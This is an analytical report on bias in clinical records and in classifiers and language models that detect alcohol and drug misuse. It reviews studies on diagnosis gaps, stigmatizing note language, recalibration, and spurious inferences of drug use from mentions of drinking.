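Clinics run by Kaiser Permanente Washington collect the symptom information that the VA study lacked. Patients who score 7 or more on AUDIT-C fill in a checklist of the eleven DSM-5 symptoms of alcohol use disorder. *Assessing Bias in Documentation of Alcohol Use Disorders in Primary Care Settings*, a University of Washington dissertation (Ellis, 2023), used these checklists to study 14,442 patients in eight groups defined by sex and by race or ethnicity.

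Before adjustment, the share with a recorded diagnosis ranged from 12.2% of Asian men to 21.7% of Black women. After Ellis adjusted for drinking and symptoms, the range narrowed to 11.0% to 15.1%. Asian and Latino men were still less likely to have a diagnosis than White men (11.0% and 11.7% against 15.1%), but Black and White patients of the same sex had similar rates. Women were more likely than men to have a diagnosis before adjustment (20.9% against 17.6%), and adjusting for AUDIT-C scores alone left most of that gap. Adjusting for symptoms as well made the rates almost identical (14.6% and 14.5%). Ellis concludes that drinking and symptoms probably account for much of the variation in diagnosis.

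It would be easy to read this as a refutation of the VA study, but the two studies differ in several ways.

| | Vickers-Smith and colleagues | Ellis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 700,012 veterans, 91% men | 14,442 primary care patients, 68% men |
| Black patients | About 137,000 | 838 |
| AUDIT-C scores | 0 to 12 | 7 to 12 |
| Diagnoses counted | Any in about 20 years of records | Primary care diagnoses within a year |
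| Main adjustments | Drinking, age, other diagnoses | Drinking, symptoms |

The most important difference, which the table doesn't show, is that 18.1% of Black men and 18.2% of White men in Ellis's data had a diagnosis before any adjustment, so there was almost no gap for symptoms to explain. The sample also excludes everyone with a score of 4, where the VA gap was widest. It includes so few Black patients that the adjusted estimate for Black men could be anywhere from 11.4% to 17.5%, so a modest bias in either direction is possible.

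Clinicians in Washington could also read the completed checklists, which may be why they diagnosed patients with similar symptoms at similar rates. If so, the result wouldn't apply to clinics where doctors rely on their own impressions. Both studies could be right about their own health systems.

The Kaiser records had smaller gaps between groups but were still inaccurate. Among patients who reported six or more symptoms, which DSM-5 classes as severe, clinicians recorded a diagnosis for only about 37% to 43%, depending on the group. A model trained on these records could have similar error rates in all eight groups and still miss most people with a severe disorder.

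The pattern by race also varies between health systems. In a larger sample of 439,375 Kaiser patients, Ellis, Hallgren and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of alcohol use disorders documented in electronic health records*, found that Black and Latino patients mostly had fewer recorded diagnoses than White patients, the opposite of the VA pattern. In *Changes in Substance Use Diagnoses in the Great Plains*, Black and White patients did not differ significantly, while Hispanic and Native American patients were less likely to have the diagnosis. A correction for race based on VA records could therefore make a model worse for the Kaiser patients in Washington.

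There is much less evidence about social details. Ellis and colleagues compared patients by neighbourhood deprivation, a measure that combines income, employment, education and housing, and found no consistent pattern in diagnoses. That is mildly reassuring, but a neighbourhood average is a poor guide to whether a doctor would treat a particular man differently after he lost his job.

### Who gets called "combative"

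The wording of notes also varies between groups of patients. Stigmatizing language is wording that doubts, blames or disparages a patient without adding clinical information. In *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 15,006,940 notes for nine terms, including "combative", "belligerent", "unmotivated" and "difficult patient". The notes were on 851,130 adults whom New York City's public hospital system treated between July 2022 and June 2023.

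These terms appeared in only 0.6% of notes and in the records of 3.1% of patients, but in the records of 15.9% of homeless patients and 15.3% of patients diagnosed with an alcohol or drug use disorder. After adjustment for age, race, insurance, other illnesses and several kinds of visit, the odds of having one of these terms in the record were 2.4 times as high for homeless patients as for others, and 3.1 times as high for patients with an alcohol or drug diagnosis as for those without one. Differences by race were smaller and did not follow the pattern of the VA diagnoses. White patients had the highest rate (4.7%), followed by Black patients (4.1%), and the rate for Hispanic patients was 2.1%.

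A word search can't separate unfair descriptions from accurate ones. For example, a man in alcohol withdrawal may really be combative. Patients with more notes also have more chances to be described with one of the nine terms. The researchers adjusted for outpatient and emergency visits but not for time spent on a ward, where the terms were ten times as common as in outpatient notes. Some of the link with homelessness could come from longer hospital stays.

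Estimates of how common stigmatizing language is depend heavily on the word list. *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* (Bradford, Bratches and colleagues, 2024) found it in 29% of 221 hospital stays, but 63 of the 66 instances were the word "abuse", which is part of the official name of some diagnoses. Ellis found a stigmatizing label in 18.6% of alcohol diagnoses, or 88.5% if the older official terms "alcohol abuse" and "alcohol dependence" counted. The link with homelessness seems more robust, because Bradford and colleagues used a very different word list and also found it, with an almost identical odds ratio.

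The wording's association with diagnoses could lead a model to learn a shortcut, which means relying on a cue that correlates with the answer in training data instead of on the relevant evidence. If "belligerent" appears mostly in the notes of patients with alcohol or drug diagnoses, a model could learn to treat the word as a sign of drinking. A homeless man who doesn't drink but once argued with a nurse would then be at particular risk of being wrongly flagged for alcohol use.

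### When the model learns from past treatment

Some models learn to predict what clinicians did, such as which drug they prescribed. These labels can reflect unequal care even when they are all correct.

For *Revealing the impact of social circumstances on the selection of cancer therapy*, Sun, Zack and colleagues (2024) collected social workers' notes on 2,496 breast cancer patients at the University of California, San Francisco. About 70% of the patients had received a targeted drug, which acts on particular features of a tumour. The researchers masked drug names in the notes and fine-tuned several encoders to predict from the notes alone who had received one.

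The best encoder reached an AUROC of 0.721, meaning it would score a patient who received a targeted drug above one who didn't about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used only demographic data, marital status and smoking history did little or no better than guessing. The researchers then deleted words about one topic at a time. Performance fell most without words about past abuse, risk of death and social support, and surprisingly little without those about insurance and income.

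Suppose a hospital used a model like this to suggest who should get a targeted drug. If the hospital's doctors had prescribed these drugs less often to women with violent partners, the model could give such a woman a lower score because of what her social worker wrote. A test against past prescriptions would count the lower score as correct.

Sun and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of disparities in treatment, but the study can't establish that the prescribing was unfair. Targeted drugs suit only some tumours, and the researchers did not compare patients with the same type. A patient close to death may have good medical reasons to forgo a drug, and her social worker would probably write about dying. Some notes may also have been written after the treatment and could describe its effects. In any of these cases, a model trained to imitate the prescriptions would learn the association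 between the notes and the prescribing, even if it doesn't indicate what the next patient needs.

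## Do alcohol and drug misuse classifiers miss some groups of patients more often?

Some classifiers miss certain groups of patients more often, but which group they miss depends on the hospital, the drug and the model. The most detailed evidence comes from classifiers that researchers at Loyola and Rush, two Chicago-area hospitals, developed and tested up to 2022. The technology is now old, but the researchers published error rates by race, age and sex, and at Rush they measured errors against patients' own AUDIT answers instead of diagnosis codes.

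### From notes to a risk score

The alcohol classifier began in Loyola's trauma centre. Loyola Medicine's *Loyola Researchers Find Artificial Intelligence Can Identify Trauma Patients Who Misuse Alcohol* describes a dataset of 91,045 notes on 1,422 patients. Lin, Sharma and colleagues later ran the classifier at Rush. Their paper, *External validation of a machine learning classifier to identify unhealthy alcohol use* (2022), explains how it handles such notes and reports the results.

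Like SMART-AI, the classifier works from concept codes, with one code for both "alcohol abuse" and "problem drinking" and another for "no alcohol abuse". Every code gets a number, which is higher if the code appears often in this patient's notes and rarely in other people's. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

logit(p) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the estimated probability of unhealthy alcohol use, the x's are the numbers for the codes, and the w's are the weights. The logit of a probability is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. Training adjusts the weights until p tends to be high for patients whose AUDIT answers show misuse and low for everyone else. With the cut-off at 50%, the classifier flags anyone whose total is above zero.

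Of the 16,091 concepts in the Loyola notes, the researchers identified 16 that predicted alcohol misuse. Loyola Medicine names seven of them: intoxication, drinking problems, liver imaging, thiamine, marijuana, neglect and "sexually active". Hospitals commonly give thiamine (vitamin B1) to patients who are dependent on alcohol, so a classifier that weights it heavily is partly detecting patients whose doctors already suspected heavy drinking.

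None of the seven terms refers to a job, housing or insurance. "Sexually active" comes closest to a social detail. It has no obvious connection to drinking, though it may have been a proxy for youth. "Neglect" is harder to interpret because it could mean self-neglect, neglect by someone else or, after a head injury, a failure to notice one side of the body.

### Why two thirds of the flags were wrong

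At Rush, nurses and social workers asked newly admitted patients whether they drank, and anyone who did was supposed to take the full AUDIT. Lin and colleagues ran the classifier on 53,650 admissions and compared its flags with the screening results. The classifier had a sensitivity of 66%, a specificity of 98% and a positive predictive value of 35% when it used notes from the first 24 hours.

Even with a specificity of 98%, most of the patients the classifier flags would not have unhealthy alcohol use, because only 900 of these patients, or 1.7%, had it according to the screening. The classifier would correctly flag about 594 of them and wrongly flag about 2% of the 52,750 patients without the condition, or 1,055 people. About 36% of the 1,649 flags would therefore be correct, which differs slightly from the published figure because of rounding.

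The classifier came from a trauma setting, where a much larger share of its flags would be correct because more than a quarter of patients misuse alcohol. If 250 of every 1,000 patients misused alcohol, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 165 correct flags and 15 wrong ones, making 92% of flags correct.

A hospital can reduce the wrong flags by raising the cut-off, but it will then miss more people. Lin and colleagues show the trade-off using notes from the whole hospital stay:

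| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 93% | 76% | 6% |
| 40% | 87% | 92% | 16% |
| 45% | 82% | 97% | 31% |
| 50% | 76% | 98% | 46% |
| 55% | 69% | 99% | 59% |

Using notes from the whole stay gives better results at the 50% cut-off than using only the first day's notes. But the median stay was three days, and a flag raised at discharge is of little use to the ward.

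Some of the flags counted as errors may have been correct. Lin and colleagues reviewed the charts of the 792 patients whose flags from the whole-stay version contradicted the screening result, and judged that 583 of them did have unhealthy alcohol use. If those judgments are right, 86% of the version's flags were correct, rather than 46%.

That figure is probably too generous. The review counted a past diagnosis, with no other evidence, as "probable" unhealthy use. Of the 797 patients it classed as cases, some of whom the classifier had missed, 415 had a history of misuse but no current misuse. The reviewer also relied largely on the same notes as the classifier, so both could make the same mistake about a patient who stopped drinking years ago. Still, patients understate their drinking to hospital staff. About 37,000 of the patients at Rush never took the full AUDIT, mostly because they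 said they didn't drink, and some of them probably weren't telling the truth.

### Whose risk the alcohol classifier underestimated

In *Bias Assessment and Correction in Machine Learning Algorithms*, Borgese, Joyce and colleagues (2021) checked their group's alcohol classifier for differences between patient groups. Among trauma patients, it underestimated risk for Hispanic patients compared with non-Hispanic White patients. On medical and surgical wards, it underestimated risk for Black patients compared with White patients, and for patients aged 18 to 44 compared with older ones.

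The age result is a problem for a screening tool because the patients it should find are often young. At Rush, patients with unhealthy alcohol use had a median age of 49, compared with 61 for the others. One plausible explanation for the age result is that the classifier relies on signs of long-term damage. Among the Rush patients, 34% of those with unhealthy alcohol use had liver disease, compared with 7% of the rest, but a 25-year-old heavy drinker has usually not had time to develop it.

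Borgese and colleagues tried to correct the underestimates by recalibration, which converts the model's scores into new ones without retraining it:

logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p)

The old probability is p and the new one is p′. The intercept, a, moves every score up or down, while the slope, b, spreads the scores out or pulls them together. A developer estimates a and b from patients whose true status is known, and can do so separately for each group.

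Suppose the model underestimates risk for Black patients, and the developer sets a to 0.6 and b to 1 for them. A patient with a score of 40% has a logit of −0.41. Adding 0.6 gives 0.19, which converts back to 55% and puts the patient above a 50% cut-off. Another patient's score rises from 10% to only 17%, so the classifier still misses him.

Borgese and colleagues tried adjusting the intercept, the slope and both together, but their measures of bias improved slightly or not at all. This may be because neither adjustment changes the order of patients within a group. With a cut-off of 50%, changing the slope alone can't even change any flags, because the logit of 50% is zero and multiplying by a positive slope doesn't change a logit's sign. Changing the intercept does change flags, but if a heavy drinker's notes barely mention alcohol and he scores 10%, the only way to flag him is to flag everyone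 in his group who scores 10% or more, and most of those people don't have a drinking problem.

Recalibration therefore works well when a model has ranked patients correctly but scored them all too low. It can't supply information that the notes lack or that the model doesn't use. Similarly, the classifier's sensitivity and specificity did not improve when Lin and colleagues calibrated it for the lower rate of unhealthy alcohol use at Rush.

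### Why recalibration worked for opioids

*Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (2021) reports a similar audit using data from two health systems, with 1,000 patients in the original dataset and 53,974 in the external one. The classifier missed 32% of Black patients with opioid misuse and 17% of White patients. After recalibration, the measured gap disappeared, with little change in the other error rates.

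Recalibration lowers the false-negative rate for Black patients from 32% to 17%, so it must lift 15 of every 100 Black patients with opioid misuse over the cut-off. A small adjustment can do this only if many of them were already just below the cut-off. That may be the main difference from the alcohol classifier, but a single audit of each is too little evidence to conclude that recalibration suits one drug and not the other.

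The Black patients whom the opioid classifier missed also had higher risk scores for death and readmission than the White patients it missed, and a higher risk of death than the Black patients it correctly flagged. Notes on very sick patients may give little space to drug use because they cover so many urgent problems, but the audit did not test this. An average error rate understates the harm when the patients a tool misses are at higher risk of death.

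### SMART-AI and the opposite error

Many of the same researchers developed SMART-AI, the 2022 model that covers alcohol, opioids and other drugs together. Afshar and colleagues trained it at Rush on 54,915 patients and tested it on 16,917 hospital stays from the following year. The pandemic had changed who was in hospital, so they first recalibrated the model with a flexible curve instead of the straight-line formula.

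The classifier performed best on opioids, where it found 87% of cases and 76% of its flags were correct. It did worst on the mixed category of other drugs, such as cocaine and sedatives, where it found 60% of cases and only 39% of its flags were correct. At Loyola, where annotators determined the correct labels by reading charts, its AUROC was 0.88 for alcohol and 0.94 for opioids.

The researchers estimated which concept codes raised the scores in a sample of 2,000 stays. The strongest were ethanol for alcohol misuse, heroin for opioid misuse and cocaine for other drug misuse. These top codes are reassuring, but codes with smaller weights can still affect the scores in combination.

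The audit by group covered misuse of any substance:

| Group | Stays with misuse | False negative rate | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 315 | 22% | 29% |
| Men | 708 | 16% | 25% |
| Aged 18–44 | 433 | 16% | 19% |
| Aged 45 or older | 590 | 18% | 30% |
| Black | 445 | 18% | 29% |
| White | 353 | 19% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 159 | 15% | 20% |

The racial gap in missed cases is gone. Women's higher miss rate could be due to chance, or to the lower AUDIT cut-off for women, which means some women who count as cases drink less and are harder to spot.

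But a larger share of the flags on Black patients were wrong. Misuse was more common among Black patients (7.2% of stays, against 5.7% for White patients), which should have made their flags more reliable, so the difference in misuse rates can't explain this. Afshar and colleagues describe the false positive rates of the two groups as similar. Calculated from the table, the rates are about 2.6% for Black patients and 1.4% for White patients. Both are low, but among patients who didn't misuse any substance, Black patients were nearly twice as likely as White patients to be flagged.

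The older alcohol classifier underestimated risk for Black patients on the wards, while SMART-AI may overestimate it. If so, raising Black patients' scores based on the earlier audits would have made SMART-AI worse. The apparent overestimate could also partly reflect label bias. If screening questionnaires miss more Black patients with a real problem, some of SMART-AI's extra flags were correct.

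Pooling the substances could also hide a gap for alcohol alone. The audit includes only the 54% of stays in which staff completed the screening. In the training period, unscreened patients were older and more likely to die in hospital or leave against medical advice. The error rates may therefore not apply to unscreened patients, for whom a hospital would most want an automated screen.

### What a gap doesn't explain

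In the opioid audit, "heroin" and "substance abuse" were among the top features for every racial group, yet the false negative rate was nearly twice as high for Black patients as for White patients. Neither the top features nor the error rates show which words caused this gap.

Several causes would produce the same figures. Clinicians may ask some patients less about drugs, so the notes contain less evidence of drug use. They may use terms that the software doesn't recognise, or the reference standard may be less accurate for one group. The model may also give weight to a detail, such as a diagnosis or a living arrangement, that is associated with drug use in one group but not another. These causes need different remedies, so asking better questions on the ward would help with the first but wouldn't correct a misleading weight in the model. Testing whether a particular phrase affects the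 classification requires a counterfactual edit, which changes that phrase and leaves the rest of the note the same.

The published gaps also concern race, ethnicity, age and sex, not the social details in a note. At Rush, 59% of patients with unhealthy alcohol use had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, compared with 34% of other patients. A model trained there could learn to associate signs of poverty with drinking, even though the national survey shows almost no such link. Comparing error rates by insurance type would be an easy first check, because hospitals already record it.

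### Language models in 2026

Language models now do much of this work, and researchers have begun to report the models' errors by patient group. Goodman‐Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, tested eight models on discharge summaries from the infectious diseases service of a Sydney hospital. Each model extracted information from each summary by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient had ever injected drugs. One of the researchers had read all 859 summaries and found 149 patients with documented injecting.

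The best model overall was Llama 3.3, a 2024 Meta model that can run on a hospital's own computers. It found 82% of the 149 patients and wrongly flagged only one other person. The best combination of diagnosis codes found 32%.

Llama 3.3 missed injection drug use much more often in older patients. It found 107 of the 121 people under 52 who had injected drugs (88%), but only 15 of the 28 who were 52 or older (54%). With so few older patients, the true figure for that group could be anywhere from 33% to 71%, but even 71% is well below the result for younger patients.

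Goodman‐Meza and colleagues also read the summaries that the model misclassified. Of the 27 patients it missed, 17 had injected in the past and 10 were current users, and the wording was often subtle or indirect. Older patients may be more likely to have stopped injecting long ago, in which case the problem is how the model handles old history and has little to do with age itself. The researchers did not check whether the gap remained among patients with similar histories. They also compared age groups only on Llama 3.3, although two of the other models scored higher on injecting drug use, so a different model might shrink the gap.

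The differences by sex were small: the model identified 85% of women and 80% of men who had injected drugs. It identified 89% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients who had injected drugs and 80% of non-Indigenous ones. By Goodman‐Meza and colleagues' own counts, it flagged about 42% of all Indigenous patients and 12% of the others, although they say it made positive predictions less often for Indigenous patients. These rates are close to the documented rates of 46% and 15%. An accurate model should behave this way when its task is to report what is in the summary, even though the difference in flagging rates means it fails demographic parity.

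They judged fairness by the "80% rule", under which a gap is acceptable if the lower group's figure is at least 80% of the higher group's. The age gap fails, with a ratio of 61%. But the rule is lenient when applied to sensitivity. The opioid classifier found 68% of Black patients with misuse and 83% of White patients with misuse, a ratio of 82%, so it would have passed even though it missed Black patients almost twice as often as White patients.

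Trujeque, Simonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Identification of Nonprescribed Fentanyl Use in Electronic Health Records*, looked for illicit fentanyl use in the records of US veterans. They extracted 250 characters of text around each mention of the drug, and at least three physicians labelled each of the 7,389 snippets. The models then had to distinguish illicit fentanyl from prescribed fentanyl and from other mentions, such as allergies and drug tests.

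Trujeque and colleagues compared the models by F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A fine-tuned Llama 3 model did best on street fentanyl, with an F1 of 0.87. The researchers compared patient groups using Bio-ClinicalBERT, an encoder that needs less computing power and scored 0.80. Its F1 was 0.71 for Hispanic patients versus 0.82 for others, and 0.76 for women versus 0.80 for men. The range of uncertainty for women ran from 0.43 to 0.94, which is too wide to show whether the encoder did worse for them. F1 also combines missed cases with false positives, so we can't tell whether the encoder missed more Hispanic patients who used fentanyl or wrongly labelled more who didn't.

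The words that pointed most strongly to street fentanyl were "consumption", "purchased" and "streets", none of which describes a patient's circumstances. The short snippets probably helped, because the 250 characters around the word "fentanyl" will often leave out that the patient is unemployed, making this less likely to affect the classification. However, the model can't find drug use that a clinician described without one of the search terms.

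Neither study covers alcohol, and few comparable results exist for current alcohol models. Newswise describes a keyword-based algorithm that searches three years of a patient's records for signs of alcohol problems. Its developers acknowledged that their test sample was small and mostly White and non-Hispanic, and that the algorithm did not correct for biases.

Small samples make such gaps hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the opioid audit (32% against 17%), researchers need about 125 patients with the condition in each group. If unhealthy alcohol use were as common as screening found at Rush, they would have to screen about 7,400 patients per group to find that many.

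## Do language models infer substance use that a note does not record?

Some do. Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, reported drug use for 44% of patients whose notes recorded none, and it made this mistake much more often when the patient drank or smoked. The task was to extract what the notes recorded, so these answers were errors even if drinkers are more likely to use drugs.

Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, tested whether language models infer drug use from drinking and smoking. Their notes came from the Social History Annotated Corpus (SHAC), a collection of 4,480 social history sections from MIMIC-III and the University of Washington. The sections average 37.5 words, according to Dogan, Yu and Peng (2026), in *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes*. One section includes the line "Tob (-), EtOH - a glass of wine 1-2x/month,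 IVDU (-)", meaning no tobacco, a glass of wine once or twice a month and no intravenous drug use. Human annotators marked each mention of alcohol, tobacco, drugs, work and living situation, and labelled whether any substance use was current, past or absent.

### Two questions per note

Sakib and colleagues used the MIMIC-III part of SHAC and split the task into two steps. The model first had to copy out any words in the note that referred to drugs, or answer that there were none. It then had to classify the drug use as none, current, past or not applicable in a multiple-choice question. For a patient who "occasionally uses alcohol" and "denies any illicit drug use", the right answers are current for alcohol and none for drugs. An answer of "current" or "past" counted as a false positive if the annotators had found no drug use or the note left it unknown.

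The researchers tested Llama-3.1-70B, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-72B and Llama3-Med42-70B, a version of Llama with extra medical training. All four are open models that a hospital can run on its own computers. In the simplest set-up, called "zero-shot", the models got instructions but no worked examples.

Zero-shot Llama-3.1-70B wrongly reported drug use in 66% of the notes that recorded current or past drinking and 29% of the others. For smoking, the figures were 61% and 30%. Sakib and colleagues published percentages without counts, but the percentages fit a total of 367 notes with no recorded drug use, and simple subtraction then separates drinking from smoking:

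| Use recorded in the note | Notes | Notes with drug use wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Neither alcohol nor tobacco | 146 | 28 (19%) |
| Tobacco only | 76 | 36 (47%) |
| Alcohol only | 59 | 33 (56%) |
| Both | 86 | 63 (73%) |

The man in the invented note, a social drinker who quit smoking ten years ago, belongs in the bottom row. His note says "No drug use", which should make him easy to classify. The published rates combine notes like his with notes that never mention drugs, so we can't tell how often the model contradicted an explicit denial.

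Sakib and colleagues suggest that the model picked up society's assumptions about substance use from its original training text. That is plausible, but the model may instead have applied the category "Drug" too broadly. Alcohol and nicotine are drugs in the pharmacological sense, so a model asked to copy out all "Drug" words might copy out "EtOH" and then correctly report that the patient currently uses it. This answer would still be wrong under SHAC's rules, but it would not reflect an assumption that drinkers use other drugs. Publishing the words the model copied out in the first step would help settle which explanation is right.

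### Deleting the alcohol mentions

Models could make more errors on drinkers' notes for reasons unrelated to the mention of alcohol. To check, Sakib and colleagues deleted the alcohol mentions and ran the models again. In a separate test, they did the same with the smoking mentions. The table gives the false positive rates before and after the alcohol deletion.

| Model | Drinkers' notes | Other notes |
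|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, zero-shot | 66.2% → 55.2% | 28.8% → 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, three examples | 48.3% → 38.6% | 11.7% → 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 32.4% → 26.9% | 12.2% → 12.2% |
| Llama3-Med42-70B, three examples | 66.9% → 53.1% | 16.2% → 16.2% |
| Qwen-72B, three examples | 62.8% → 51.7% | 46.9% → 45.0% |

Deleting the alcohol mentions lowered the error rate on drinkers' notes for every model, which is decent evidence that those mentions caused some of the errors. But for zero-shot Llama-3.1-70B, the rate fell by only 11 points, less than a third of the original 37-point gap between drinkers' notes and the others. Even that fraction overstates how much of the gap the deleted words explain, because the deletion also lowered the rate on the other notes, which can mention alcohol too (as in "denies alcohol"). As a result, the gap shrank only to 30 points.

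Smoking explains little of the difference in false positives between drinkers and other patients. Among patients with no recorded smoking, the model's false positive rate for drug use was 56% for drinkers and 19% for everyone else, again a gap of 37 points. After the alcohol mentions were deleted, the rates were 41% and 16%, which still left a gap of 25 points.

The deletion may have left misleading fragments in the notes. Sakib and colleagues describe removing "triggers", which in SHAC are the words that signal a topic, such as "alcohol". If they removed only those words, "Patient occasionally uses alcohol" would become "Patient occasionally uses", which sounds more like drug use than the original. Deletion can also garble a denial, turning "no alcohol or drugs" into "no or drugs". This might be why the error rate on the other notes rose from 12% to 16% when Llama-3.1-70B had three examples.

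Doctors also record drug use differently for patients who drink and those who don't. For a patient who uses nothing, they can write a single phrase such as "denies tobacco, alcohol and drugs". For a drinker, they have to describe the alcohol use and record the denial of drug use separately, or they may leave drugs out. Drinkers' notes could therefore contain fewer clear denials of drug use. If so, part of the gap arises because those notes are harder to classify, and that part would remain even if the model ignored drinking.

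A better test would keep the drug line fixed and replace the whole alcohol line, changing "social drinker" to "does not drink" in some notes and the reverse in others. It should also measure the baseline share of answers that change when the same note is run again, which Sakib and colleagues don't report. Their removal test shows that the shortcut exists, but 37 points overestimates its size.

### Men, women and the limits of comparing them

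With zero-shot prompting, Llama-3.1-70B wrongly reported drug use for 71% of male drinkers and 54% of female drinkers. Sakib and colleagues conclude that models inappropriately rely on a patient's gender, but their data can't establish this.

In this observational comparison, the researchers linked each note to the patient's sex in MIMIC-III and compared the error rates for men and women. They didn't test the same note with "he" changed to "she", so the men's notes could differ from the women's in many other ways. For example, 53% of the men without recorded drug use had a history of smoking, compared with 34% of the women. If the male drinkers were also more likely to smoke, that alone would raise their error rate. The model also couldn't have used the patient's sex if the social history section didn't reveal it, which may be true of some notes.

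The sample is also small. The percentages imply 104 male drinkers and 41 female ones, so the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 35 percentage points. Among patients with no recorded drinking, there was almost no gap (28% for men and 29% for women). Qwen-72B showed the opposite pattern among drinkers, with errors for 68% of women and 61% of men, although Sakib and colleagues describe the bias as persisting across models. Their figures by sex for patients who both drank and smoked can't come from the same notes as the overall figure, because the rates for men (85%) and women (82%) are both higher than the combined rate (73%).

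There is some independent evidence that language models associate drinking with men. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, gave nine models the social details from 958 French clinical notes, with gendered wording removed, and asked them to guess each patient's gender on a seven-point scale. Several models were more likely to guess "male" if the patient drank or smoked. Some of the nine students who did the same task on 100 notes showed similar tendencies. But the researchers asked the models to guess, and men in this population may really have drunk more. A model that links drinking to men might also link men to drug use, but Ngo and colleagues didn't test that.

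### Examples, warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Sakib and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the errors by changing the prompt. Three worked examples showed the model correct answers for different patterns of substance use, and another version had up to eight. A warning told the model never to assume that one behaviour implies another and to answer "none" if the note didn't mention something. The step-by-step prompt kept the examples and asked the model to find the relevant information and explain its reasoning before answering. The false positive rates for Llama-3.1-70B were:

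| Prompt | Drinkers' notes | Other notes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 |
| Three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 |
| Up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 34.7 |
| Warning | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 |

Every prompt reduced errors, but most barely narrowed the gap between drinkers' notes and the rest. Three examples cut errors by about 18 points on drinkers' notes and 17 points on the rest, so they seem to have improved the model's performance on the task without much reducing its reliance on the shortcut. Only step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap noticeably, and even then 61 of the 64 remaining errors concerned patients who drank or smoked.

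The benefit also depended on the model. Step-by-step reasoning cut Qwen-72B's error rate on drinkers' notes from 63% to 29%, and the warning cut it to 34%. For the medical model, Llama3-Med42-70B, the warning cut the error rate only from 67% to 63%. With the same three examples, the medical model made more errors on drinkers' notes than ordinary Llama-3.1-70B, so extra medical training does not necessarily prevent this problem.

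Fine-tuning on SHAC notes cut the small Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 73% to 32% on drinkers' notes and from 37% to 12% on the others, about level with the much larger model using step-by-step reasoning. But the fine-tuned model still wrongly reported drug use for 36% of smokers, compared with 7% of patients with no recorded smoking. Smokers in the training notes may really have had more recorded drug use. If so, inferring drug use from smoking would also work on those notes, and fine-tuning would be unlikely to remove that shortcut.

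For all these results, Sakib and colleagues report only false positives, so a model that answered "none" for every patient would have a perfect score. The warning pushes the model towards "none" and could have caused it to miss real drug use, which wouldn't be visible in the published figures. A hospital choosing between these prompts would also need the false negative rates.

### Do newer models make the same mistake?

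Much stronger models have replaced the ones Sakib and colleagues tested. Nobody seems to have used a current model to repeat their comparison of drinkers' and non-drinkers' notes, so the evidence on newer models is indirect.

The closest study is by Dogan and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on SHAC. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The researchers gave them the full annotation guidelines and 50 worked examples, asked each question three times and took the majority answer. Both models did worst on drug use. On drug details, o4-mini had a precision of 88% and a recall of 74%, while Gemini had 74% and 69%. These scores cover every detail of a mention, such as the type of drug and how the patient took it, so a precision of 88% doesn't mean that o4-mini wrongly labelled 12% of non-users.

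If anything, o4-mini was too literal, recognising "homeless" as a living situation but not "on the streets". When Dogan and colleagues checked a sample of 100 records, they found 78 apparent errors, but 23 of these were due to the answer key or the scoring. Some of the false positives in the earlier SHAC test may also have been annotation mistakes, though probably not enough to explain false-positive rates above 60%.

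Other studies have found far fewer false positives, even with models of a similar age. *Enhancing substance use detection in clinical notes with large language models* (Harel-Canada, Salimian and colleagues, 2025) reports a specificity of 97% for the same Llama-3.1-70B across eight categories of drug use, with no examples in the prompt. The task was easier, because about half the sentences had nothing to do with drugs and the model read one sentence at a time, so it would often not have seen that the patient drank. The researchers had also revised their prompt after several rounds of checking errors.

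In the Sydney study by Goodman‐Meza and colleagues, Llama 3.3, a slightly later model, wrongly flagged only one patient as having injected drugs. In an emergency-department study, *Computable Structured Phenotype Versus Large Language Model Identification of Opioid Use Disorder*, a language model had near-perfect specificity compared with two physicians' judgment. None of these studies reports errors separately for drinkers, so a shortcut could still be present. But a false positive rate of 66% is clearly not typical of language models identifying drug use in notes, and the rate depends heavily on the prompt and the task.

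Even a very accurate model can make inferences that the text doesn't support. Harel-Canada and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 804 examples and tested it on 6,443 sentences. It made 433 errors, of which 258 were unsupported inferences. The model inferred heroin use from drug injection 126 times, illicit use from mentions of prescription opioids 103 times, and drug injection from hepatitis C five times. These count as extraction errors even though many would be reasonable guesses in conversation, since people who inject drugs often use heroin.

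The differences by race were small in this model. The gap in F1 score between the best- and worst-scoring racial groups averaged 4.5 points, and the largest gap was 7.1 points, for misuse of prescription opioids.

Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, gave two OpenAI GPT-5.4 models of different sizes the same hospital discharge summaries with three differently worded prompts. For each of 17 items, including some social circumstances, the models had to answer "yes", "no" or "not documented". Most of the disagreement between prompts disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented", so the wording mainly affected whether a model treated missing information as a denial, and less often whether it reported something as present. However, Murin did not check the answers against human labels, so the study would not detect a model that invented the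 same drug use under all three prompts.

### Adding race and gender to a sentence

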